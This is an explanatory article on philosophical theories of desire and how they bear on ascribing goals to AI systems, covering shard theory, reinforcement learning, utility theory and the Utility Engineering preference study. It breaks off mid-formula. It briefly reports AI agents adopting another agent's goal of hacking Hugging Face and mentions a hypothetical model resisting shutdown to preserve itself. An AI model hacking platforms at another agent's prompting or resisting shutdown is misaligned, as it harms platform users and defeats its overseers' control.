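# Theories of desire and what it means for an AI system to have a goal: belief-desire psychology, reward theories and shard theory

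## What does a reader need to know about desire, reward and goals?

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so, such as wanting a friend to recover or the home side to win. Philosophers agree on most examples of desire but disagree about what kind of state it is. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree in much the same way about the word "goal". For example, the claim that a chess program "wants to win the game" can mean at least three things.

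On the utility-theoretic reading, saying that the program wants to win describes a ranking of outcomes. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The program wants to win if it chooses its moves like an agent that gives winning the highest number and maximises expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome.

On the shard-theoretic reading, the sentence is shorthand for shards, which are sets of influences on decisions that the system learned in training and that become active in particular contexts. *Shard Theory*, a page on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, applies the idea to both brains and artificial networks. A chess program might have one shard that responds to exposed kings and another that responds to undefended pieces, and play winning chess without any internal representation of winning.

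The stance-based reading goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves without understanding its code or circuits, by assuming that it will do whatever is most rational given the aim and rules of chess. Predicting a system this way is called taking the intentional stance towards it. On this reading, it is right to say that the program "wants to win" so far as the prediction works. The predictions are the same whether the ascribed states are called desires or "Intentional whatnots".

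In an ordinary game of chess, all three accounts may fit the program. If the rules changed so that the first player to lose every piece won, and the program had this information, a utility maximiser that ranked winning highest would start giving its pieces away. A bundle of influences trained on ordinary chess might keep guarding the queen. An interpreter would watch a few games and ascribe whatever goal best predicted the moves, perhaps "wants to keep its pieces", and might find that more than one description worked. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives a mathematical treatment based only on outward behaviour, in which one system can usually be interpreted in several ways.

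Researchers also combine the readings. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a definition on which a decision is directed at a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that function. A mouse that turns towards the cheese at every junction scores higher than one that wanders at random. The goal is a utility function, but we ascribe it because it predicts behaviour well. Work on language models often takes the same approach. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a utility function fits the models' choices between outcomes better as the models grow. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) applies a harder test by checking whether the preferences carry over to new cases, and its results cast doubt on their coherence.

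An old objection is that software has no goals and that the goal belongs to its operator. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, accepts this for calculators and compilers but finds it less and less useful for AI agents, which browse the web, write code and carry out long projects. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which they got from another AI agent, not from a human.

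### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Levine uses a delivery drone to distinguish goals from beliefs. Whether the drone delivers dinner or an explosive depends on its goal, but even with the harmless goal, it will leave a pizza among moving cars if its map marks a highway as the delivery address. Belief-desire psychology likewise explains action by what an agent wants together with what it believes will bring that about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, stresses that this kind of account identifies desire by its role alongside belief rather than by any feeling.

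A belief and a desire can have the same content. One person may believe that there is milk in the fridge, while another wants there to be milk in the fridge. If the fridge is empty, the first person is mistaken and should change her mind, but the second has made no mistake and would naturally go and buy some. Since Elizabeth Anscombe, philosophers have described this as a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs should match the world, whereas the world satisfies a desire by coming to match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperatives.

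The literal meaning of the comparison is less clear. It may mean that beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. Or it may mean that the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause changes in the world that satisfy them. Philosophers have not settled on either reading. Some also ask whether a single mental state, called a "besire", could have both directions of fit, because such a state could move someone to act without a separate desire.

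The same contrast appears in mathematical work on agents. Levine describes active inference, a tradition from neuroscience that represents a goal as a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. For example, an agent whose distribution is concentrated around a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. In this account, perception changes the agent's beliefs to fit the world, while action changes the world to fit its goals. Beliefs and goals are both probability distributions, so they differ in little besides their direction of fit.

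### Kinds of desire

Most theories treat a desire as a desire for a state of affairs, even where ordinary speech names an object. If Nora wants tea, she presumably wants to drink some soon, not to own a cup she never drinks or to drink one next year. Spelling this out shows what would count as getting what she wants. This is harder to do for a creature that cannot be asked. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse, which might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger.

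An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. It can have other motives too, as when a father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he sleeps badly when the child is in trouble. An instrumental desire is a desire for a means to something else, such as wanting to catch the bus because it goes to work. A realizer desire, which is easy to confuse with an instrumental one, is a desire for something that would itself count as achieving what the person wants. For example, someone who wants to be civil may want not to shout at a drunk in the street, because holding back is a way of being civil rather than a means to it. Chess has both relations, since capturing the queen is usually a means to winning and checkmate is itself the win.

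Desires also differ in whether they are currently affecting what someone thinks or does. Ben has wanted new skates for two months, but for most of that time, including when he is asleep, the desire has no effect. It is a standing desire during those periods and becomes occurrent when he passes a sports shop and slows down. An occurrent desire does not always determine what someone does. A person can be making breakfast while still distracted by a desire to stay in bed. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real and treat the rest as dispositions to produce them. But standing desires do seem to explain things. Nora notices an unfamiliar tin in a friend's kitchen because she likes to try new teas, and she had that desire before she saw the tin.

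### The families of theory

Someone who wants tea tends to go and make it, to enjoy the thought of it, to think it a good idea and to keep coming back to it. Most theories of desire pick one of these effects, or something behind them, and take it to be what desire is. With Nora's tea as the example, the families are these:

- Action-based: she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her tea. This is the most widely held view.
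- Pleasure-based: she is disposed to be pleased when it seems that she has tea and displeased when it seems that she has not.
- Good-based: she believes that having tea is good or, in a later version, having tea appears good to her.
- Attention-based: her attention keeps going to considerations that seem to count in favour of tea.
- Learning-based: her mind uses representations of having tea to drive learning from reward.
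- Holistic: she has enough of the features associated with desire, whether an inner state plays the right causal roles (functionalism) or her behaviour as a whole supports the interpretation (interpretationism).

### Reinforcement learning

The learning-based family borrows its central notion from reinforcement learning, and so does shard theory. An agent, which may be an animal or a program, is in some state, takes an action, and receives a number that indicates how good or bad the result was. That number is the reward signal. The agent's policy is its rule for getting from states to actions, and it may involve chance: go to the favourite restaurant nine times in ten, try somewhere else the tenth. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out the problem, the agent has to find a policy that makes the expected sum

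r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Many steps on the way to a reward bring no reward themselves. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, gives the example of coffee: drinking it is rewarding, grinding the beans almost certainly is not, yet a good learner grinds the beans. It can do so because it keeps an estimate, for each state, of the reward still to come. This estimate is the predicted reward. The learner improves it by means of the prediction error:

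δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula, s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are the predicted rewards for the two states, γ is again the discount factor, and δ (delta) is the error. δ is positive when the outcome is better than predicted. The learner replaces V(s) with V(s) + αδ, where the learning rate α (alpha) sets how much each error changes the estimate.

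Suppose drinking a cup of coffee gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and all the predictions start at zero. On the first morning, the predictions stay at zero until the agent drinks. Then δ is 10, and the predicted reward for having a cup in hand rises to 5. On the second morning, the agent gets no reward for going from ground beans to a cup in hand, but the cup's predicted reward makes δ 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the predicted reward for ground beans rises to 2.25. After many mornings, the predictions settle at 10 for the cup and 9 for the ground beans, and drinking the coffee produces no error. If the kettle breaks one morning after the agent has ground the beans, so there will be no coffee, δ is 0 + 0 − 9 = −9.

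The point of temporal-difference learning, which uses the formula above, is that the learner can correct a prediction before the final outcome is known. Haas illustrates this with a weather forecast. On Monday the chance of rain on Saturday looks like 90 per cent, and on Tuesday it looks like 60. A temporal-difference learner lowers Monday's forecast on Tuesday instead of waiting until Saturday to correct it.

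In the 1990s neuroscientists found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely resembles this error, which is largely why philosophers of desire discuss this piece of learning theory. Reinforcement learning also includes algorithms that adjust the policy directly without estimating V, and others that plan ahead with a model of the environment.

### "Reward" and "value"

The words "reward" and "goal" change meaning from one discipline to the next. In ordinary speech a reward is a thing, such as a biscuit or a bonus. In machine learning it is a number, which a researcher designs to convey the task. That number expresses the designer's goal, which Levine notes trained agents often do not adopt as their own. Animals have no designer to set their rewards. The taste of an apple arrives as a sensation, and the brain has to determine how rewarding it is, though researchers still dispute how it does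 this.

"Value" is even more ambiguous. In reinforcement learning it means V(s), an estimate of the reward to come from state s. Neuroeconomists, who study how the brain makes choices, use it for the subjective worth the brain assigns to options in order to compare them. Earlier economists mostly treated it as a construct, claiming only that people choose as if they maximise it. Moral philosophers tend to mean what is worth wanting, or what a person stands by on reflection. Shard theorists mean a learned influence on a person's decisions. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend's smile that activates a person's reward centre. This strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, and the person acquires a value that influences them towards seeing friends.

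From here on, the terms have fixed meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Also called |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The quantity that drives reinforcement learning, in a brain or a training program | Reward, reinforcer |
| Predicted reward | A learner's estimate of the reward to come, V(s) | Value, expected value |
| Prediction error | Reward received plus discounted predicted reward, minus what the learner had predicted | Reward prediction error, δ |
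| Utility | The number that a utility function assigns to an outcome | Value, in some economics |
| Value | Any contextual influence on an agent's decisions, whether or not the agent endorses it | Shard, in looser usage |

### How developers train a language model

A language model begins as a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the network to give the actual next token a higher probability. This stage, called pretraining, uses a very large amount of mostly human writing. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, usually with reinforcement learning. Levine lists two more recent additions: character training, which shapes the model's personality and values in the everyday sense, and reinforcement learning on math and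 coding tasks whose answers a program can check. The reward signal therefore acts on a network that has already learned to continue what people write, including what they write about their own wants. According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), reinforcement learning arguably makes such models better at behaving in a coherently goal-directed way.

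## Is a desire a disposition to act on one's beliefs?

Most philosophers since David Hume have assumed that desire is essentially a state that moves people to act. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the *Introduction* to a volume of essays on desire, call this the main dogma of the subject because many debates rely on it but few writers defend it in detail. The existing defence goes back to a claim about reason.

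### Hume and Davidson

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never gives anyone a motive to act. He thought that people reason either by working out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or by drawing conclusions about matters of fact from experience. Someone can calculate the price of ten oranges and learn that the ones on the stall are sweet, but she won't go to the stall because of either discovery unless she wants something the oranges would give her.

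Hume also argued that passions, which for him included emotions as well as desires, do not represent anything. They are therefore neither true nor false, and reason deals only with truth and falsity. A passion can rest on a false belief about what exists or which means will work, but then the mistake is in the belief. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

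Modern Humeans keep the conclusion but can hardly use these arguments. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a doctoral thesis critical of the Humean view, follows the philosopher Elijah Millgram in pointing out how much Hume assumes. Hume takes all reasoning to be about mathematics or facts, which anyone who believes that people can reason about what to do will deny. He also holds that passions have no content, whereas a desire in the modern sense is a desire for something to be so. And if the arguments worked, they would prove more than most Humeans want, because a person who wanted an orange, knew how to get one and did nothing would be making no mistake in reasoning.

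The modern theory takes its form from Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which traced an action to two states, a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. The same movement also alerts a prowler outside. His desire and belief give his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, although the two are a single action.

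Davidson's more disputed claim was that the pair causes the action. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many philosophers of the time were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without acting for that reason. Suppose Ada wants fresh air and also wants to annoy her brother, who feels the cold, and she knows that opening the window would do both. If she opens it only for the air, she still has both pairs of desire and belief, and either would justify what she did. Davidson's answer was that the desire for air and its matching belief are her reason because only that pair caused her to open the window.

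Causation is not quite enough, though. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* describes a man who wants a girl to notice him and believes that tripping over would make her do so. If her presence makes him so nervous that he trips, he has not tripped on purpose. The belief and desire have to cause the action "in the right way", and there is no agreed account of what that way is.

Davidson's pro attitudes included urges and wants, but also moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions. This leaves open the possibility, which Michael Smith tried to rule out, that what moves a dutiful person is simply a belief about her duty.

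### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defended a claim about motivating reasons, the ones that explain what somebody does. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, lecture notes on Smith's paper, illustrates the term with a man standing on someone else's foot. The pain this causes is a reason for him to get off, whether or not he cares, and philosophers call it a normative reason. If he stays because he wants to hurt the other person and believes that he is doing so, that desire and belief are his motivating reason. Smith's conclusion is only about motivating reasons, so it does not imply that people ought to do whatever they want.

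In Smith's later book *The Moral Problem* (1994), the argument has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to desire.

An agent needs a belief as well as a desire, because a goal does not determine an action until the agent has some idea of what would achieve it.

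Some critics deny premise 1. Russ Shafer-Landau objects that someone who acts from duty need not be trying to bring about any state of affairs. For example, a witness may tell the truth just because she swore to, and not to achieve anything further. A Humean can reply that "goal" just means a purpose, and that the witness's purpose was to tell the truth. This reply saves the premise but weakens the suggestion that every action is a means to some wanted outcome, so the argument depends more on the other two premises.

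Premise 3 is the one that most anti-Humeans need to deny. They can accept that the witness is in a state that the world must fit, and add that this state is her belief that she ought to tell the truth. It would then be a besire, a state with both directions of fit. Smith replied that no state can have both, because a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false, while a desire that p tends to survive. Holton thinks this argument is confused, because the two directions can concern different contents. Someone who believes that racism is wrong is disposed to reduce racism, not to make it wrong. Her state can respond to evidence about whether racism is wrong and also lead her to reduce it. Holton thinks this leaves Smith with an argument from economy, that besires explain nothing that beliefs and desires do not already explain.

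Critics have also attacked the notion of fit. Anscombe illustrated fit with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases differ from the man's list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if they differ from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Smith replaced this talk of mistakes with the causal claim that people tend to lose a belief when things appear to contradict it, while a desire tends to last and to move them to act.

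Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, test Smith's definition against ordinary cases. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what looks like a puddle ahead and has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. She would revise her belief only if she believed the appearance was accurate, but Smith cannot mention belief in his definition, because the definition is meant to explain what beliefs are. The definition also has trouble with desires. Sue wants the 49ers to win, but she stops supporting them as soon as they start losing. By Smith's test her state looks like a belief that they will win, though it is plainly a desire.

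The circularity is less damaging if belief and desire are defined together, by how they jointly produce behaviour. But it still means that direction of fit cannot be an independent test of whether a moral judgement is a belief or a desire, which Smith's argument needs. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) proposes that the difference between belief and desire concerns what ought to happen, not what tends to happen. Sobel and Copp had already argued that a normative account would face the same circularity. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith's paper in the same journal and year, credits Smith with clarifying the debate but denies that the arguments settle it in the Humeans' favour.

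### The simple and refined definitions

Even if every action needs a desire, there might be more to desire than moving people to act. Action-based theorists hold that there is not. The simplest version of their theory is:

*Simple:* an organism desires p if and only if it is disposed to act in ways that bring p about.

The theory requires only a disposition to act because people often want things they are not currently trying to get. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a mango but cannot face going out to the shops. She still wants one, and would get one if it were less trouble.

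The definition fails because it makes desires out of tics. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in a way that brings stuttering about, so according to the simple definition she wants to stutter. What is missing is any link to her beliefs:

*Refined:* an organism desires p if and only if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring p about.

The woman does not meet this condition, because she would probably slow down if she came to believe that talking fast made her stutter. The refined definition also allows for mistaken beliefs. A man who wants to catch the Leeds train but misreads the board walks to the wrong platform, though his behaviour would get him to Leeds if his belief were true. Robert Stalnaker built this into a definition of desire as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to bring p about in a world where one's beliefs were true. Pineda-Oliva (2021),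 in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, widens "beliefs" to include perceptions and memories, so that the definition can cover a dog.

A disposition can exist without showing itself, as glass is fragile before anyone drops it, so the theory can account for the desires of sleeping people and for desires that lose out to stronger ones. Pineda-Oliva also claims that it explains why desires end. Someone who wants to ask her boss for a raise normally stops wanting to once she has asked, since there is nothing left for her to do about it. Some good-based theorists hold that her desire is an appearance that asking is good. On that view it is hard to see why the desire should stop, because asking may look just as good afterwards. The obvious counterexample is a desire that continues while things are going well, such as wanting a long and healthy life. Pineda-Oliva replies that people who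 have this desire have not finished satisfying it.

### Three hard cases

Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes he will double fault if he serves in a certain way. The thought makes him nervous, and the nerves make him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he does not want one.

The player may not satisfy the refined definition if we take the word "whatever" literally. He could also fault by stepping over the line or by hitting the ball into the stands, and he is not disposed to do either. But this reply works only if his anxiety is limited to some ways of faulting. A player who became anxious about every way of faulting would again be a problem for the definition.

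Ruth Millikan and David Papineau have a more general solution. They define desires by their function, or roughly what a state is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In the same way, a desire has the function of producing actions that satisfy it, even when it fails to. The tennis player's belief causes a double fault, but causing faults is not a function of beliefs. A drawback of this solution is that it makes desire depend on history, if biological functions come from evolution. An exact copy of a person that came together by chance would behave just as she does, but its states would have no such functions, so it seems to follow that the copy would want nothing.

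Warren Quinn's case is harder to dismiss. Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw turned off, but not in order to hear music, the news or anything else. Philosophers call this character Radioman. Quinn thought the state gives Radioman no reason to turn on radios and does not make sense of his doing so. Good-based theorists conclude that he has no desire to turn them on, because he sees nothing good in it. The philosopher May likewise holds that Radioman's mental states do not rationalise the act and reveal nothing about it that he thought favourable. The case also appears in arguments about whether language models want anything.

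Pineda-Oliva replies that Radioman does want to turn on radios. People do some things for no further purpose, such as following a bird's flight with their eyes, and their desire to do them is enough to explain why they do. Radioman might protest that he detests turning on radios, but a drug addict may say the same about drugs while taking them, and we conclude that she wants the drug and wishes she did not. Pineda-Oliva also gives a variant of the example, in which an evil demon gives someone a disposition to be in noisy places. In a quiet room, he turns on a radio if there is one, or opens the window to let in the traffic noise, or starts singing. Most people would readily say that he wants noise.

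The bird-watcher is a weak comparison, since she presumably finds something appealing in the bird. The noise-maker is a better one, I suspect because he has many ways of getting what he is after. Quinn doesn't say whether Radioman does too. If he would look for a new battery when a radio was dead, or cross the street because he believed there was a radio in the café, then the refined definition applies to him, and it seems natural to say that he wants radios to be on, however odd that is. If he only reaches for the knob when he sees a radio, he has something closer to a habit.

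Pineda-Oliva also answers the objection that habits and intentions move people to act but are not desires. A habit needs a particular trigger and produces much the same behaviour every time, like pacing whenever the phone rings. An intention controls an action while it is going on, which is why people cannot sensibly intend two incompatible things, though they often want both. These distinctions are plausible, but they mean that a definition of desire needs more than a disposition to act. They also leave part of Quinn's argument unanswered, because even if Radioman wants to turn on radios, that desire may not give him any reason to do it.

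The remaining cases suggest that the definition excludes some desires. Someone might want pi to be rational, want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. No action could bring about the first two, and acting to influence the committee would defeat the point of the third.

One reply is that these are wishes, not desires. This seems reasonable for pi, but it is hard to say which other cases should count as wishes. A fan watching the home side on television cannot affect the match, yet wanting the home side to win is an ordinary desire. An action-based theorist can say that the fan has a disposition to act but no way to exercise it. She would put on her old scarf if she believed that would help. Pineda-Oliva treats the desire for cooler weather in this way. Some philosophers extend the idea to the stranger cases, claiming that the dispositions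 exist even if no sensible person would act on them.

Smith suggested that someone who desires p will be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery with p as the prize. Sobel and Copp point out that Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, which nobody could give her as a prize. Only the first of these replies works for the committee case. It may be best to concede that a few attitudes resemble desires in how they feel and what they make people think about, but have no connection to action.

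Federico Lauria goes further and imagines Romeo so depressed that his motivational system no longer works. Romeo still wants Juliet to do well and knows how he could help her, but he has no disposition to do so. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this is conceivable. Someone who has lived with severe depression might find it easier to conceive of. A functional theorist can also accept the description, because a broken system may still contain states whose function is to produce action.

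### Can a judgement move someone by itself?

Suppose a mother judges that it would be good to go to a meeting at her child's school. She looks up the time, finds a babysitter and sets off in the rain. She is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her there, so under the refined definition she has a desire to go. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that a judgement about what is good, or about what one has reason to do, can produce such a disposition without any earlier desire. If they are right, the definition fails to distinguish desires from these judgements.

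The usual Humean response is that she must have wanted to go, or she would have stayed at home. Mark Platts argued that this is false if it means that she felt a desire, since she may have felt only reluctance, and empty if "desire" just means whatever moved her. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* makes a similar distinction, noting that most of us want to visit the dentist only in a weak sense that is compatible with dreading it. Smith tries to avoid both problems by treating desires as dispositions, which need not be felt but are still distinct from beliefs. This gives the claim content, but Humeans then have to show, rather than assume, that such a state is present whenever someone acts.

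Thomas Nagel, in his version of the objection, grants that the mother wants to go to the meeting. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes his remark that an agent's desire to act often has the same motivation as the act. The mother may both want to go and actually go because she sees that the meeting matters for her child. Her desire would then accompany the action but not explain it.

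Humeans have a better argument, which is that a person can lose the motivation while keeping the judgement. A mother who becomes depressed may still believe that a meeting is worth attending but have no inclination to go. Humeans conclude that her earlier motivation must have needed something besides the belief. Anti-Humeans can answer that depression may block a belief that would normally move her, much as Humeans say that sleep or a stronger desire can block a desire. The case therefore shows that the belief does not always motivate, which most anti-Humeans can accept, but it does not show that the belief never motivates on its own.

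Part of the disagreement is about where desires come from. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong Humean theory on which action requires desire and reasoning can produce a new desire only from an existing one. PhilPapers' overview *Desire and motivation* reports that some rationalists think beliefs can produce desires. They can accept Sinhababu's first claim and reject the second. Smith's later position, in *The Moral Problem*, is similar. He holds that to judge an action good is to judge that one would desire to do it if one were fully rational, and that a rational person who makes this judgement will come to desire it. Belief and desire remain distinct, but a belief can give rise to a desire, which helps explain why May lists the book among the works opposed to Humeanism.

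The action-based theorist could also add to the definition something that judgements of goodness lack, such as a disposition to take pleasure in the outcome. This would separate the reluctant mother from someone who looks forward to school meetings, but it gives up the claim that desire is only a disposition to act. David Lewis tried to distinguish desires from judgements of goodness more formally, arguing that rational people revise their beliefs about what is good by different rules from those that govern their desires.

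## How do beliefs and desires become a utility function?

An action-based theory can identify what Nora wants but not how much she wants it. If she is disposed to get tea and also disposed to get coffee, the theory does not predict which she will choose when she can have only one. Decision theorists measure the strength of a person's desires by which gambles the person would accept.

Suppose Nora ranks tea (A) above coffee (B) and coffee above water (C). This ranking leaves open whether coffee is nearly as good as tea or barely better than water. To find out, we offer her either a coffee for certain or a gamble that gives her tea if she wins and water if she loses. She will gamble if she is almost sure to win and take the coffee if she is almost sure to lose. Somewhere in between, she will not mind which she gets. Suppose this happens when the gamble gives a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance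 of water. If we set the utility of tea at 1 and the utility of water at 0, then

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

If she had been indifferent at a 20% chance of tea, the utility of coffee would have been 0.2. We can also use her actual utility for coffee, 0.7, to predict choices she has not made yet. A 50% chance of coffee, with water otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.35. She should therefore prefer a 40% chance of tea, with water otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.4.

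### The representation theorem

These predictions assume that Nora's preferences fit together in certain ways. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated the assumptions as axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks A over B over C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
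- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to an otherwise identical gamble with the same chance of B.

They proved that an agent satisfies all four if and only if some utility function represents its preferences, meaning that it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is for temperature. If we had given water 10 and tea 20, coffee would have had 17, which is still 70% of the way from water to tea. We can't use the scale to compare people, so we can't conclude from Nora's 0.7 that she likes coffee more than Ben does.

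The usual defence of transitivity is that a person whose preferences go in a circle can lose money indefinitely. If she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, a trader can charge her a penny for each swap until she has her original drink back, then start again. Independence is more controversial. Maurice Allais pointed out that many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

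Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. Later theorists, including Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. This raises the question of whether behaviour can determine both what someone believes and what they want.

### Summary or cause?

The theorem shows that a utility function exists for Nora's preferences, not that anything in her corresponds to it. On a modest view, utilities just summarise what she prefers. It would then be circular to say that she took the coffee because its utility was 0.7, since we got the number from her choices. A realist about utilities also claims that Nora has an inner state that varies in strength with the utilities and, together with her beliefs, causes her choices.

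The modest claim can be true of a program when the realist claim is false. Suppose a program stores a separate answer for every pair of drinks and gambles, and the answers happen to satisfy the axioms. The program has a utility function in the modest sense, but changing one stored answer would leave all the others as they were. If a program instead stored one number for coffee and calculated its choices from it, changing that number could affect every choice that involved coffee. A realist expects minds to be more like the second program.

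Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of actions the system performs and 0 to every other sequence. A utility function is therefore informative only if we decide in advance what the outcomes are, so that the system's choices could have failed to fit it.

Some uses of an AI system's utility function require stronger assumptions than others. To predict how a language model will answer more questions of the same kind, a utility function that summarizes its answers is enough. Someone who warns that a model will resist being shut down because it ranks its own survival highly also assumes that a ranking found by asking questions will guide the model's actions. That assumption would be justified if an inner state caused both the answers and the actions, or if there were evidence that the summary holds across many kinds of behaviour. A plan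 to find a model's utilities in the network and edit them requires the realist claim.

### Lewis on desire as belief

Decision theory also gives a way to test whether a desire could be a belief that something is good. Lewis argued in papers of 1988 and 1996 that it could not, at least on one precise version of the idea. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out his argument in Jeffrey's framework, where beliefs and desires are both about propositions. C(A) is the probability that an agent gives to A, and V(A) is how desirable she finds it. V(A) is an average over the ways A might turn out, weighted by how probable each is given A:

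V(A) = Σ V(A & Aᵢ) × C(Aᵢ | A)

For example, suppose a mother thinks that if she goes to the school meeting, there is a 60% chance it will be useful and a 40% chance it will be useless. If a useful meeting has a value of 1 and a useless one has a value of 0, going has a desirability of 0.6.

According to the thesis that Lewis called "desire as belief", every proposition A has a partner Å, which we can read as "A is good", and a rational agent desires A exactly as much as she believes Å. Let A be that the mother goes to the meeting. Lewis's simpler argument, from 1996, runs as follows:

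1. By the thesis, V(A) = C(Å).
2. The thesis holds whatever she believes, so it still holds if she learns that A is true. Her credence in Å is then C(Å | A), and this must also be how desirable she finds A.
3. Learning A does not change how desirable A is, because V(A) was already an average over the ways in which A might be true. So V(A) = C(Å | A) even before she learns A.
4. From 1 and 3, C(Å) = C(Å | A), which means that whether she goes has no bearing on how probable it is that going is good.
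5. This equality cannot survive every reasonable change of belief.

For example, suppose the mother gives a probability of 0.3 to each possibility in which going is good, whether she goes or stays at home, and 0.2 to each in which it is not. Then C(Å) is 0.6 and C(Å | A) is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, which is also 0.6. Now she gets evidence that rules out the possibility that she stays at home and going is not good. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.8, so C(Å) rises to 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, while C(Å | A) stays at 0.6. The desirability of going would have to be both 0.75 and 0.6. She has done nothing irrational, so Lewis blamed the thesis. Requiring the desire only to be close to the belief does not help, because the gap can be large.

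Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek replied that the argument depends on which version of decision theory we use. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by how likely A would be to bring them about, not by how likely they are given A. Suppose the mother's going would be a sign that her child is in trouble but would not cause the trouble. Before she decides, causal decision theory does not count the trouble against going. Once she learns that she is going, she thinks trouble more likely and expects a worse afternoon. Going becomes less desirable, so step 3 fails. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, answers that versions of Lewis's argument still arise under certain assumptions about how to formulate causal decision theory, and that the one formulation that blocks them has its own problems.

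Step 3 is disputed even within Jeffrey's framework. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that the step contradicts the standard formulation of the theory Lewis was using. Schwarz derives the step from Jeffrey's account by keeping the value of each possible world fixed while the probabilities change. Rejecting the step would not save the simple thesis, because the same 2015 paper refutes every version with only two levels of goodness without relying on step 3.

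Hájek and Pettit prefer to let Å depend on the agent's state of mind, as it would if "good" meant something like "what I would want on reflection". New evidence might then change which proposition Å is, and the argument works only if Å stays the same. Lewis thought this answer was too easy, because nothing would make Å the claim that A is *objectively* good. He seems right that the proposal gives up what many opponents of Hume wanted, though it still connects desires to beliefs.

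The argument helps a Humean somewhat with the case of the mother who goes to the meeting out of duty, since it suggests that her desire to go cannot simply be her degree of belief that going is good. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it does not affect good-based theories that treat desires as appearances of goodness rather than as beliefs.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

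Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied this framework to 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and showed them to the models in pairs. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times.

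The models did not always give the same answer, so the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as varying randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

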